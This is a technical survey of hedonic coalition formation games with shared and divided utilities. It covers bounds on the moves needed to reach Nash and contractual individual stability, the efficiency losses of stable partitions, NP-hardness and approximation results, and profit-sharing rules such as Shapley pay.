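The proof uses only monotonicity and the number of different values that U can take, so the bound of n(d − 1) moves holds for every monotone joint utility, including those that are not submodular or not defined by a table of skills. The 2021 conference version of *Hedonic Expertise Games* also reports simple dynamics that reach Nash stability in "a relatively low number of moves" for a larger class than expertise games.

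The earlier team with positions to fill has a matroid rank utility when every agent has ability 1. Under such utilities, a team of at most κ agents can have only whole-number values from 0 to κ, so the agents reach a Nash stable partition in fewer than nκ moves. For 30 agents in teams of at most four, the more exact bound is 7 · 4 · 2 = 56. The greedy method can also find a Nash stable partition for these utilities, but the bound on moves shows that the agents can reach one quickly without a planner.

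Skill levels need not be whole numbers. If every skill has the same three levels, 0, 1 and 2.7, a team's utility depends only on how many skills it has at each level, so with 20 skills there are at most 231 different values. For any fixed number of levels shared by all skills, the number of values is bounded by a polynomial in m, the number of skills.

The number of values can be much larger if the levels differ between skills. If agents either have or lack each of 20 skills worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time, every combination of skills has a different total, so U can take more than a million values. Each further skill doubles this number, and the bound on moves is no longer polynomial in the size of the table.

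Approximate stability avoids this problem. Suppose that agents move only if doing so multiplies their utility by more than 1 + ε, for some fixed ε > 0. When no such move is left, the partition is approximately Nash stable. Followers still have enough reason to move, because they leave a team worth at most U(T) for one worth more than (1 + ε)·U(T).

Each round now multiplies the value in one of the q places by more than 1 + ε. If v_max is the highest value of any allowed team and v_min the lowest positive one, the value in each place can rise at most

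1 + log(v_max / v_min) / log(1 + ε)

times, where the extra 1 allows for a first rise from zero. In an expertise game, v_max/v_min is at most m times the ratio of the highest to the lowest positive level in the table. Its logarithm is therefore at most polynomial in the length of the table, and so is the number of moves for any fixed ε.

For example, suppose v_max is a million times v_min and ε = 0.1. The value in each place can then rise at most 145 times, so 30 agents in teams of at most four need at most 7 · 145 · 2 = 2,030 moves. *Computing Stable Coalitions* (2015), which studies how to share rewards so that coalitions are stable, gives a bound of the same form for submodular valuations. Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, 1/ε and the logarithm of the ratio between the largest marginal contribution and the smallest non-zero increment.

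We can therefore get as close to exact Nash stability as we like by allowing more moves, with no limit like the 1 − 1/e for core stability.

### The open case

*Hedonic Expertise Games* gives no polynomial bound for exact Nash stability when the skill levels are unbounded, and no later paper appears to have settled the question. Caskurlu and Eser prove that, in any game with a shared utility, a greedy algorithm finds a strongly individually stable partition in polynomial time. In a monotone game, such a partition is also Nash stable. However, their time bound is polynomial in the length of a list of coalitions, which is much longer than the table of skills.

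Finding a Nash stable partition is probably not NP-hard, because the problem is in PLS, and no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. To see that it is in PLS, we can score a partition by adding up the joint utilities of its full teams, and treat the partitions that one round could produce from it as its neighbours. If a partition is not Nash stable, we can find a neighbour with a higher score in polynomial time by trying each agent's move to L. Every local optimum is therefore Nash stable. It is not known whether the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, is PLS-complete, or neither.

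This reasoning depends on the guarantee that a Nash stable partition exists. Without that guarantee, even deciding whether one exists can be hard. In *Existence, Computation and Efficiency of Nash Stable Outcomes in Hedonic Skill Games*, Gourvès and Monaco prove that this decision is NP-complete in a related model where agents use their skills to complete weighted tasks.

Some games with unbounded levels are nevertheless easy. If κ is a fixed number, the earlier method of forming the best full teams first also gives a Nash stable partition. A similar method works when only the leftover team is small, however large κ is:

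1. Among the agents without a team, find the r + 1 who would have the highest joint utility as a group.
2. Put them in a team and fill it up to κ members with any other free agents.
3. Repeat until q teams are full. The last r agents form L.

To see that the result is Nash stable, take any agent i in a full team T. When T formed, i and the members of L were still free. The joint utility of these r + 1 agents is therefore at most that of the group chosen for T. Adding more members to that group cannot lower its utility, so U(L ∪ {i}) ≤ U(T), and i has no reason to join L. This argument also uses only monotonicity.

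With 100 agents and κ = 9, there are 11 full teams and one agent left over. The method needs only the values of the 4,950 pairs, although there are about 1.9 trillion possible teams of nine. With 98 agents, the leftover team has eight members, and the method must search through groups of nine. The case that remains open therefore involves both unbounded levels and a leftover team that grows with the number of agents.

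### Swapping out agents who add nothing

Contractual individual stability is easier to achieve because the agents left behind can veto a move. With a monotone utility, an agent can therefore leave only if her team's joint utility stays the same without her. We call an agent critical if her departure would lower her team's utility, and redundant otherwise.

The veto can keep a poor partition stable. Suppose κ = 3, agent A is alone with skills 1 to 4, and three other agents, who have skills 1, 2 and 3 respectively, form a team. Each of the three would raise their utility from 3 to 4 by joining A, so the partition is not Nash stable. But all three are critical to their team, so the partition is contractually individually stable.

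If U takes only d different values, agents can reach contractual individual stability by making permitted moves in any order. Each such move raises the mover's utility and lowers nobody's, so there can be at most n(d − 1) moves. For unbounded levels, this bound has the same weakness as before. *Hedonic Expertise Games* therefore uses swaps, which give a polynomial bound that does not depend on the levels at all. The algorithm starts with q full teams and a leftover team L and repeats one step:

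**If a full team T has a redundant member i, and some agent j in L would raise the team's utility by taking her place, swap i and j.**

In the partition {B,D,E}, {A} from the earlier example, D and E are redundant because B has skill 1. Replacing E with A raises the team's value from 3 to 5 and gives {A,B,D}, {E} in a single step.

The published proof that the algorithm stops quickly relies on the claim that each swap increases the number of critical agents, but this claim can fail. Let κ = 3, let D have only skill 1, and let a new agent F have only skill 2. In the partition {D,E,F}, {A}, agents D and F are critical in their team, and E is redundant. Swapping E with A gives {A,D,F}, {E}. Since A has skills 1 and 2, D and F are now redundant, and A is the only critical member. The number of critical agents has fallen from two to one in the full team and from three to one in the whole partition.

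The bound of n·⌊n/κ⌋ swaps is still correct, for a different reason: **an agent who leaves a full team in a swap never returns to it.**

To prove this, consider the set of agents who would add nothing to T. Suppose agent k is in this set and the algorithm swaps i for j. Let R be the team T without i.

1. Since i is redundant, R is worth as much as T.
2. By monotonicity, R ∪ {k} is worth at most as much as T ∪ {k}, which is worth the same as T and therefore the same as R. So k adds nothing to R.
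3. By submodularity, k also adds nothing to the larger team R ∪ {j}.

The set therefore never shrinks as the team changes. When agent i leaves, she joins the set, because she adds nothing to R and so nothing to R ∪ {j}. She then stays in it. The algorithm brings an agent into a team only if she adds something, so it never brings i back.

Each full team can thus lose each agent at most once. The κ agents in the team at the end have never left it, so each team makes at most n − κ swaps. The total is therefore at most q(n − κ). For 30 agents in teams of at most four, the bound is 7 · 26 = 182 swaps, whatever the skill levels. Finding each swap takes at most about 2n value queries.

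It remains to show that the final partition is contractually individually stable. Suppose no more swaps are possible, and let i be a redundant member of a full team T. Since no swap is possible, no member of L would add anything to T. By submodularity, they add nothing even if they all join, so T ∪ L is worth U(T). By monotonicity, L ∪ {i} is worth no more than T ∪ L, so i would not gain by joining L.

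Neither part of the proof relies on skills, so the algorithm finds a contractually individually stable partition with polynomially many value queries for every monotone submodular joint utility.

Submodularity is essential to the algorithm, unlike the imitation rule. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each add 1 to any team, while agents 3 and 4 add 3 if they are together and nothing if they are apart. This utility is monotone but not submodular. With κ = 3, start from {1,2,3}, {4}. Agent 3 is redundant, but replacing her with agent 4 would leave the team's value at 2, so the algorithm stops immediately. Yet agent 3 would raise her utility from 2 to 3 by joining agent 4, and agents 1 and 2 would lose nothing, so the partition is not contractually individually stable.

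The set of agents who add nothing can also shrink in this game. Agent 3 adds nothing to {1,2}, but would add a value of 3 if agent 4 joined first. Each swap would still raise the value of a full team, so the algorithm would eventually stop, but the bound on the number of swaps would again depend on how many values U can take.

Contractually individually stable partitions can be easy to find even when teammates do not share a utility. Bullinger and colleagues study games in which each agent's utility is the sum of her values for her teammates. When there is a maximum team size but no minimum, their algorithm finds such a partition in polynomial time, correcting an inaccuracy in an earlier algorithm. For the same games, they prove that deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete.

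## How much total utility do stable partitions lose?

In the running example with κ = 2, the partition {B,C}, {A,D} is core stable and Nash stable, and its total utility of 20 is the highest possible. In some other games, every core stable partition has a total far below the maximum.

Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that when agents share a joint utility and there is no size cap, the price of anarchy and the price of stability of the core are both n, the number of agents. In their example, one agent alone is worth slightly more than 1, all n agents together are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. That agent always leaves to be alone, so the total utility is barely above 1, although staying together would give each agent 1, for a total of n.

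A size cap κ lowers this bound from n to κ. In any core stable partition, each team C from a partition with the highest total has at least one member who gets U(C) or more, because otherwise C would block. Team C contributes at most κ·U(C) to the highest total, which is at most κ times what that member gets in the stable partition. The teams are disjoint, so these members are all different, and summing over the teams shows that the highest total is at most κ times the stable one.

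The proof uses only the shared utility. Some other hedonic games have much smaller losses. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (2024) gives a bound of 2 for the core in symmetric modified fractional hedonic games, where an agent's utility is the average of her values for her teammates.

### Experts who cluster

The utilities in the example with the lone agent are not monotone, since her utility falls when the others join her. But stable partitions can lose just as much total utility when utilities are monotone and submodular.

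Suppose there are κ² agents, of whom κ are experts. Every expert has level 1 in one common skill and a small level ε in a private skill that nobody else has. The other agents have no skills. A team with j experts, for j ≥ 1, is worth 1 + jε, so the team of all κ experts is the unique best team and every core stable partition contains it. Everyone else then gets 0. Placing one expert in each team would serve almost everyone better. For κ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the results are:

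| Partition | Each of 3 experts | Each of 6 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts together | 1.3 | 0 | 3.9 |
| One expert per team | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9.9 |

The experts gain 0.2 each by clustering, and the other six agents lose 1.1 each. In general, the ratio of the two totals is

κ(1 + ε) / (1 + κε),

which approaches κ as ε shrinks. The price of stability of the core is therefore κ even for expertise games, and so is the price of anarchy.

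The clustered partition is also Nash stable and Pareto optimal. *Hedonic Expertise Games* interprets its existence theorem as showing that stability does not require sacrificing efficiency. This is true if efficiency means Pareto optimality, but the partition that the theorem guarantees may still lose almost all of the achievable total utility.

When U is monotone and submodular, every partition, stable or not, reaches at least 1/κ of the best total. By monotonicity, each agent gets at least her solo utility. By submodularity, a team is worth at most the sum of its members' solo utilities, so the best total is at most κ times the sum of all solo utilities. So in the worst case, core stability guarantees no more welfare than putting each agent in a team of her own.

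The loss is smaller if returns diminish slowly. Suppose κ divides n and U has curvature c, meaning that each agent adds at least a fraction 1 − c of her solo utility to any team. Then every partition into full teams has at least a fraction 1 − c of the best total utility. With additive utilities, c is 0, so all these partitions have the same total.

### What a little tolerance can change

The experts gain little by clustering. In the game with κ = 3, each expert gets 1.3 when they cluster and 1.1 when they are spread out. No team would give an expert more than 1.3, so the spread-out partition is 1.1/1.3 ≈ 0.846-approximately core stable. This partition has the highest total utility, and it is stable if agents regroup only when each of them gains more than about 18%.

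With κ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the core loses a factor of 9.9 in total utility, but the spread-out partition is 0.99-approximately core stable. A tolerance of about 1% is therefore enough to avoid a nearly tenfold loss.

Tolerance helps less when the private skills matter more. With κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are 10,000 agents. The experts' team is worth 11, while spreading the experts out gives everyone 1.1, for a total of 11,000. If a partition only has to be 0.5-approximately core stable, one of its teams must be worth at least 5.5, which takes 45 experts. The remaining 55 experts could form a team worth 6.5, so one of their teams must be worth at least 3.25, which takes 23 experts. By the same reasoning, the next teams need at least 11, 6 and 3 experts, and the last 12 experts can each have a team of their own. At most 17 of the 100 teams then include an expert, and the total is at most 2,700,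 about a quarter of the best total.

### Stability against single agents costs less

The price of anarchy of Nash stability depends on submodularity. Let κ = 2, and suppose agents 1 and 2 are worth 1 together, agents 3 and 4 contribute nothing, and nobody is worth anything alone. The partition {1,3}, {2,4} is Nash stable because both teams are full, but its total is 0, while {1,2}, {3,4} has a total of 2. This utility is monotone but not submodular, and the ratio is unbounded. With submodularity, every partition, stable or not, loses at most a factor of κ. With the clustered experts, the loss of a Nash stable partition can come arbitrarily close to this bound.

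However, the best Nash stable partition achieves more than half of the highest possible total utility whenever the joint utility is monotone, even if it is not submodular.

To prove it, assume κ ≤ n, and let q = ⌊n/κ⌋ and r = n − qκ. Take a partition with the highest total utility, and let S be the sum of the joint utilities of its q best teams.

1. The total counts each team's utility once per member. Team sizes are at most κ and add up to qκ + r, so the total is at most κS plus r times the utility of the next-best team.
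2. The next-best team is worth at most the average of the q best, which is S/q. The total is therefore at most κS + rS/q = nS/q.
3. Fill the q best teams up to κ members with agents from the other teams. By monotonicity, these teams are still worth at least S in all.
4. If the result is not Nash stable, let the agents follow the imitation rule from the previous section. The values in the q places for full teams never fall, so the process ends in a Nash stable partition with a total of at least κS.

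The price of stability is therefore at most n/(qκ). If κ divides n, this bound is 1, so some partition with the highest total is Nash stable. The bound is largest when n = 2κ − 1, where it equals 2 − 1/κ.

A game with 2κ − 1 agents, two of them experts, is enough to reach this value in the limit. For κ = 2, let agents 1 and 2 be experts as before, with ε = 0.1, and let agent 3 have no skills. The best partition is {1,3}, {2}, with a total of 3.3, but agent 1 would leave to join agent 2. Only {1,2}, {3} is Nash stable, and its total is 2.4. The ratio is 1.375, and it approaches 1.5 as ε shrinks.

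The table gives the largest ratios over all games with a given cap κ ≥ 2.

| Stability | Joint utility | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Arbitrary, monotone, or monotone and submodular | κ | κ |
| Nash | Monotone | unbounded | 2 − 1/κ |
| Nash | Monotone and submodular | κ | 2 − 1/κ |

### Why the best partition is hard to find

A planner who can assign agents to teams could avoid these losses, but finding the partition with the highest total utility is NP-hard. *Hedonic Expertise Games* uses the set cover problem to prove that this holds even when all skill levels are 0 or 1.

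The proof adds some all-rounders, who have every skill. Adding two of them, E and F, to the running example with κ = 2 gives six agents. They need at least three pairs, so at least one pair includes neither E nor F. Everyone can get the maximum of 6 only if that pair covers all six skills by itself. {B,C} does, so {B,C}, {A,E}, {D,F} is a perfect partition.

In general, suppose we want to know whether some k of s sets cover all m elements, with 1 < k < s. We translate the sets into a game with size cap k, as before, and add

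x = ⌈(s − k)/(k − 1)⌉

all-rounders. The s + x agents are too many for x teams but fit into x + 1, so at least one team has no all-rounder. A perfect partition, in which everyone gets m, exists exactly when some k sets cover everything.

This makes three problems NP-hard:

- **Deciding whether a perfect partition exists.** This is the set cover problem itself.
- **Finding a partition with the highest total.** If a perfect partition exists, only perfect partitions have the highest total. We could therefore find one and check whether everyone gets m.
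- **Finding any Pareto optimal partition.** If a perfect partition exists, it is a Pareto improvement on every partition that is not perfect. The same check therefore works.

Dropping the stability requirements therefore does not make Pareto optimality easier to achieve.

Even checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete. Suppose each all-rounder is in a full team, and the remaining agents form a team C that lacks some skill. If some k sets cover everything, a perfect partition is a Pareto improvement. If not, every team without an all-rounder is worth less than m. Everyone outside C already gets m, so in a Pareto improvement they must all be in teams with an all-rounder. They fill every place in those teams, so the members of C can only form teams among themselves. No subset of C is worth more than C itself, so nobody can gain.

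The published proof does not require the all-rounders' teams to be full. Without this condition the argument can fail, because a redundant member of C might gain by moving to a free place in one of these teams even if no k sets cover everything.

### Pairs and triples

A partition with the highest total utility is easy to find only when coalitions have at most two agents, whereas a core stable partition is easy to find for any fixed cap on coalition size. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya solve the two-agent case by finding a maximum-weight matching, which is a set of edges with the greatest total weight among those in which no two edges share an endpoint. Each agent is a vertex, and the edge between i and j has weight 2·U({i,j}), the pair's total utility. Each agent i also has an edge of weight U({i}) to her own dummy vertex, which represents being alone. The matching gives a partition with the highest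 total utility, and Edmonds's blossom algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

They also use matching to find a partition that is core stable, individually stable and Pareto optimal. Their algorithm chooses disjoint coalitions from those with the highest utility, including as many agents as possible, and then repeats this with the remaining agents. In the earlier game with skills x, y and z, where the greedy procedure can be wasteful, matching selects {1,2} and {3,4}, so all four agents get the maximum utility. If the utility is monotone, the partition is also Nash stable. Its total utility may still be only about half of the best possible total, as happens with two experts and two agents without skills.

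Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that finding a Pareto optimal partition is NP-hard for teams of up to three. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether some triples in a given list include every agent exactly once. Their utilities are neither monotone nor submodular, but a version that is both is easy to build. Let single agents be worth 1, pairs 2, listed triples 3, all other triples 2.5 and all larger groups 3. A third member adds 1 or 0.5, and a fourth adds at most 0.5, so returns diminish. If every agent belongs to some listed triple, a perfect partition exists exactly when disjoint listed triples include everyone. The hardness therefore begins at κ = 3 even when utilities are monotone and submodular.

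### How close an algorithm can get

For arbitrary shared utilities with a list of coalitions as input, Caskurlu and Kizilkaya state that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best total within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0, unless P = NP. Their proof uses the problem of finding a graph's largest set of vertices with no edges between them. The known limit for that problem is in terms of the number of vertices, but the agents in their game are the edges. A graph with v vertices can have about v²/2 edges, so the proof gives a limit of only n^(1/2−ε) for n agents.

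A simple algorithm achieves a factor of √n, so the stronger limit cannot hold unless P = NP. The algorithm repeatedly forms the available coalition C with the highest √|C|·U(C). To prove this factor, we assign each coalition D in the best partition to the first chosen coalition G that shares a member with it. D was still available when G formed, so √|D|·U(D) ≤ √|G|·U(G), and D contributes at most √|D|·√|G|·U(G) to the best total. At most |G| coalitions are assigned to G, and their sizes add up to at most n, so the sum of their √|D| is at most √(|G|·n). Together they contribute at most √n·|G|·U(G), which is √n times the contribution of G.

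Even with monotone utilities and a size cap, the loss still grows with κ. Suppose some listed teams of κ agents are worth 1 to each member and all other allowed teams are worth 0. The best total is then κ times the largest number of disjoint listed teams, and finding that number is the κ-set packing problem. Singer and Thiery (2026), in *Submodular Maximization over Many Matroids via Ordered Local Search*, report that approximating set packing within a factor of about κ/8 is NP-hard. For weighted sets, they give an algorithm with a factor of about 0.46κ when κ is large. This algorithm applies to any shared utility with a list of coalitions if each coalition's weight is its members' total utility.

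Submodularity replaces this growing factor with a constant. Suppose κ divides n. Then some partition with the highest total utility consists of q = n/κ full teams. Finding such a partition means assigning agents to q numbered teams to maximize the sum of the teams' joint utilities, with each agent on at most one team and at most κ agents on each team. Both limits are matroid constraints on the set of possible agent–team pairs, and the sum is a monotone submodular function of the pairs chosen.

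General algorithms for two matroid constraints already give constant-factor guarantees. The factors reported in *Submodular Maximization over a Matroid k-Intersection* (Feldman and Ward, 2026) imply that adding the most useful assignment at each step achieves at least 1/3 of the best sum, and that the best algorithm before that paper achieves about 1/2. The problem becomes much harder when some teams are open only to certain agents and every place must be filled. For that case, *Submodular Maximization over Bipartite Perfect Matchings and Matroid Intersection Bases* (Chekuri, Rohwedder and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, using an algorithm that takes somewhat more than polynomial time. Here any agent may join any team, so we can always fill the remaining places without lowering the total.

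### Random teams are as good as any algorithm can guarantee

A much simpler method, randomly dividing the agents into full teams, does better than 1/2 because the same function U applies to every team. Feldman (2014), in *Maximizing Symmetric Submodular Functions*, analyses random assignment for a common submodular utility that need not be monotone. If the utility is monotone, his argument is shorter and gives a better guarantee.

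Let V be the average joint utility of the q teams in the best partition. Suppose a random team includes each agent independently with probability 1/q, and the best partition's teams are put in random order. Let a_i be the expected joint utility of the agents selected from the first i teams.

1. By submodularity, selecting each member of the next team with probability 1/q adds, on average, at least 1/q of what the whole team would add.
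2. By monotonicity, the agents selected so far would be worth at least as much with that whole team as the team is worth by itself, which is V on average.

Together, these steps give

a_i ≥ (1 − 1/q)·a_{i−1} + V/q.

Since a_0 = 0, the random team's expected value is at least [1 − (1 − 1/q)^q]·V. The team has κ members on average, and because returns diminish, fixing its size at κ never lowers its expected value. Random full teams therefore achieve, on average, at least 0.75 of the best total for two teams, about 0.704 for three, and more than 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 for any number of teams. Choosing teams at random requires no value queries.

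Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the maximum total utility in general. This follows from a result by Khot and colleagues, described in *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations* (Boehmer, 2026). When items are divided among players with the same valuation, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where every player can get value 1 from cases where the average is at most 1 − 1/e + ε. *Online submodular welfare maximization* (Kapralov, Post and Vondrák, 2012) notes that this holds even for coverage valuations, which correspond to skill levels of 0 and 1.

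This becomes a game with a size cap if the items are agents and the players are teams. The cap κ is the number of items, so every division respects it, and adding enough agents without skills makes it possible to fill every team. The total utility is then κ times the sum of the players' values, so the same limit applies to the game.

In the game with three experts and six other agents, random teams have an average total utility of 7.76, compared with 9.9 for the best partition and 3.9 for every core stable one. The greedy method that builds teams one agent at a time has a guarantee for core stability, but it puts the experts together and also gets 3.9. The random teams are Nash stable too, because every team is full.

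## What happens when a team's value is divided among its members?

Every member of a team can enjoy a shared grade in full, but partners have to split a profit. Let v(C) be the profit of a team C, with v(∅) = 0 and no negative values. Like a joint utility, v can be monotone and submodular, but agents who have to split it behave very differently from agents who each receive the full value.

### Why submodular teams form at all

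As with joint utilities, submodularity means that a team earns at most as much as its members would earn separately:

v(C) ≤ Σ v({i}), summed over the members i of C.

If any number of teams can form, the partition in which everyone is alone is core stable, however teams divide their profits. For a group C to block it, each member i would have to receive more than v({i}). By the inequality above, these payments would add up to more than v(C), the profit C has to divide. This partition also has the highest possible total profit. The argument uses only the inequality, so it holds for all subadditive profits. *Computing Stable Coalitions* describes the case of unlimited groups as almost trivial for this reason.

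In the running example, A and B earn 4 and 3 alone but only 5 together. Both would gain by pairing up if each received the full 5, as with a shared grade, but a profit of 5 has to be divided, and it is 2 less than their combined earnings apart. Even B and C, who have no skills in common, earn no more together than separately.

Agents with diminishing returns therefore need some other reason to form teams. One is that they can all use the team's resources without using them up. *You Get What You Share* (Gollapudi, Kollias and Panigrahi, 2019) describes agents who share resources or skills and look for others whose resources complement their own. Another reason is that there may be only a few places to work. If a town has two firms, or an agency funds three projects, the agents must share them even though each newcomer adds less than the last.

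### Equal division

The simplest rule divides the value equally, so every member of a team C receives U(C) = v(C)/|C|. This is a joint utility, as in Farrell and Scotchmer's partnerships. The common ranking property therefore holds, and some partition is core stable, individually stable and Pareto optimal. A study of language models, discussed later, also uses this rule.

But U need not be monotone, even if v is. Suppose v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 3 and v({1,2}) = 4. Together the agents get 2 each, so this is the stalker game described earlier, and no partition is Nash stable. Here v is additive, and therefore both monotone and submodular, so even both properties together do not guarantee a Nash stable partition under equal division.

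Equal division can also destroy submodularity. If agent 1 earns 3 and agents 2 and 3 earn nothing, agent 3 lowers the average by 1.5 when she joins agent 1, but by only 0.5 when she joins agents 1 and 2. This violates submodularity because her marginal contribution is less negative, and therefore larger, in the larger team.

The partition in which every agent is alone is still individually stable when v is submodular. If agents i and j team up, the equal share is at most the average of their solo profits. So if i would gain by joining j, then j must have the higher solo profit and would lose from the move. Agent j would therefore veto it.

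*On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) examines whether any way of dividing a team's value ensures a Nash stable partition. It shows that relaxing the requirement that members' shares add up to exactly the team's value can help. In the two-agent game, a simpler change is enough, since neither agent has a reason to move if they receive 1 and 3, their respective contributions.

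### Three ways to pay for contributions

*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies n agents who each choose one of m firms. Firms have no size limit, and each firm j has its own monotone submodular profit function v_j. The agents at firm j form a set Q, and their pay follows one of three rules.

- **Current contribution.** Agent i receives what the firm would lose if she left: u_i = v_j(Q) − v_j(Q \ {i}).
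- **Contribution on arrival.** Agent i receives what she adds to the colleagues who arrived before her. If P_i is the set of those who are still there, u_i = v_j(P_i ∪ {i}) − v_j(P_i).
- **Shapley value.** Agent i receives the average of what she would add on arrival over all possible orders of arrival:

u_i = Σ_{T ⊆ Q \ {i}} [ |T|! · (|Q| − |T| − 1)! / |Q|! ] · [ v_j(T ∪ {i}) − v_j(T) ].

The resulting games are called fair-value games, labor union games and Shapley games. Labor union games are named after heavily unionized industries, where long-serving workers often earn more than new hires with the same skills.

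If profit is the number of skills a firm covers, the first rule pays an agent for the skills that nobody else at the firm has. The second pays her for the skills that no earlier colleague has, and the third splits the value of each skill equally among the people at the firm who have it. The table applies the three rules to a firm that employs A and B and earns 5.

| Rule | A | B | Left for the owners |
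|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Current contribution | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| On arrival, A first | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| On arrival, B first | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A member's current contribution is the profit the team would lose if that member alone left. Because v is submodular, these contributions never add up to more than the team's profit, and the owners keep the rest. A member's contribution on arrival is the profit the team gained when that member joined. These contributions always add up to the whole profit, and so do the Shapley values, which average each member's contribution on arrival over all possible joining orders.

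Each rule guarantees a Nash stable partition because it has a potential, a number that rises whenever an agent makes a profitable move. For current contributions, the potential is the total profit of all firms. An agent's old pay is what her old firm loses when she leaves, and her new pay is what her new firm gains, so total profit changes by as much as her pay.

Total profit is also a potential for pay on arrival, but here the proof needs submodularity. A worker who moves is the last to arrive at her new firm, so her new pay equals what that firm gains. Submodularity implies that she adds no more to all her old colleagues than to those who arrived before her, so her old firm loses at most her old pay. Total profit therefore rises by at least as much as her pay does.

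For Shapley pay, the potential is

Φ = Σ_j Σ_{T ⊆ Q_j, T ≠ ∅} [ (|T| − 1)! · (|Q_j| − |T|)! / |Q_j|! ] · v_j(T),

where Q_j is the set of agents at firm j. When profit counts skills, a skill that h people at a firm have contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h to this sum. If one of them leaves, the sum falls by 1/h, which is exactly her share of that skill. When profit depends only on the number of agents, Shapley pay is the same as equal division, and the potential becomes the score that Suksompong uses for utilities that depend only on team size.

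The rules can lead to different outcomes. Suppose two firms in the running example employ {A,B} and {C,D}, for a total profit of 5 + 4 = 9. If workers are paid their current contributions, B receives 1 but would add 2 to the other firm, so she moves and the total rises to 10, the highest possible. Under Shapley pay she also moves, because her pay rises from 2 to 2.5. But if pay depends on the order of arrival and B joined before A, she receives 3 and stays. If C also joined before D, nobody else gains by moving, so the partition is Nash stable with a total of 9.

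In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) consider rules that pay out all of the profit and depend only on who is in the team. For any given profit functions, the only such rules that guarantee a Nash stable outcome for every set of teams and every set of choices open to the agents are generalized weighted Shapley values. Like the Shapley value, these average over orders of arrival, but the orders need not be equally likely. The theorem doesn't cover paying agents their current contributions, which may leave some profit unpaid, or paying them on arrival, which depends on history. A different rule may still lead to a Nash stable outcome in a particular game.

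The Shapley value can also take a lot of computation. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that it generally requires exponentially many marginal contributions, whereas a current contribution takes only two value queries. With a table of skills, the Shapley value can be computed just by counting how many colleagues have each skill.

### At least half of the best total profit

Under all three rules, every Nash stable partition earns at least half of the highest possible total profit. When the joint utility is not divided, a Nash stable partition could fall short of the optimum by a factor as large as the size cap κ, even if the utility is monotone and submodular.

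Let Q_1, …, Q_m be the teams in a Nash stable partition and Q*_1, …, Q*_m the teams in a partition with the highest total profit, OPT. For each firm k:

1. By monotonicity, v_k(Q*_k) ≤ v_k(Q_k ∪ Q*_k). The firm would earn at least as much if it kept its current staff and added the people it has in the best partition.
2. By submodularity, these newcomers together would add at most the sum of what each of them would add to Q_k by herself.
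3. Each newcomer i would add at most her current pay u_i. Under the first two rules, the amount she would add is exactly what firm k would pay her. Under Shapley pay, firm k would pay her at least that much, because she adds at least as much to a smaller group as to all of Q_k. If the amount were more than u_i, she would move.

Together, these steps give

v_k(Q*_k) ≤ v_k(Q_k) + Σ u_i, summed over the agents i in Q*_k.

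Each agent belongs to exactly one team of the best partition, so adding the inequalities for all firms gives

OPT ≤ (total profit) + (total pay) ≤ 2 · (total profit).

The last step holds because no rule pays out more than the firms earn. For current contributions, this again follows from submodularity.

For the first two rules, the factor 2 cannot be improved. Suppose firm X has a job worth 1 that either of two agents can do, while firm Y has a job worth 1 that only agent 1 can do. If agent 1 works at X and agent 2 at Y, the total profit is 1. Agent 1 would earn the same at Y, and agent 2 would add nothing to X, so neither moves. If they swapped, the total would be 2. This outcome is not stable under Shapley pay, because agent 2 would join X for half of its profit, and agent 1 would then leave for Y.

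Augustine and colleagues prove a slightly better factor of 2 − 1/n for Shapley pay. An example shows that this is the best possible. Firm X has a job worth 1 that any one agent can do alone, and each agent would produce 1/n at firm Y. If all n agents work at X, they produce 1 in total and each receives 1/n, so no agent gains by moving to Y. With one agent at X and the rest at Y, the total would be 2 − 1/n.

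The published proof assumes that a Nash stable partition with everyone at one firm is optimal. This example contradicts that assumption, but the bound still holds. Suppose everyone works at firm 1 in a Nash stable partition, and let R be the set of agents who would also work there in the best partition. Each of the other agents receives at least what they would produce alone at their firm in the best partition. By submodularity, these agents therefore receive in total at least what they would produce in that partition. The best total therefore exceeds v_1(N) by at most v_1(R) minus the current pay of R.

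To bound that pay, let P be a random set of k agents, where k is drawn at random from 0 to n − 1. By the Shapley formula, each member of R receives at least her average contribution to P, counted as zero when she is already in P. By submodularity, the members of R together receive at least the average of v_1(P ∪ R) − v_1(P), which by monotonicity is at least v_1(R) minus the average of v_1(P). Since P is empty with probability 1/n, the average of v_1(P) is at most (1 − 1/n)·v_1(N). The best total is therefore at most (2 − 1/n)·v_1(N).

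Under the first two rules, a partition with the highest total profit is always Nash stable, because no move can raise the potential. Under pay on arrival, such a partition is also stable against group moves, meaning that no group can move so that some of its members gain and none lose. Members who stay never lose pay when others move, so such a move would raise total pay, which equals total profit and is already at its maximum.

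Shapley pay offers no such guarantee. Augustine and colleagues change the last example so that agent 1 would produce 1/n at firm Y and each of the others 1/(n − 1). The highest total is now 2, with agent 1 at X and everyone else at Y. But in every Nash stable partition, at least n − 2 agents share the one job at X. With nine agents, the best stable total is 1.25.

| Pay rule | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
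|---|---|---|
| Current contribution | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution on arrival | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 − 1/n | at least 2 − 4/(n + 1), for n ≥ 3 |

These ratios compare total profits, including whatever the owners keep. *Profit Sharing and Efficiency in Utility Games* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2017) gives tight bounds on the price of anarchy for similar rules, which give each player an equal share, the value she adds by joining, or the value lost if she leaves. *Utility-Sharing Games* (Bilò, Bove and Vinci) keeps equal sharing and studies how limited outside subsidies can improve efficiency when a resource's utility depends on how many players use it.

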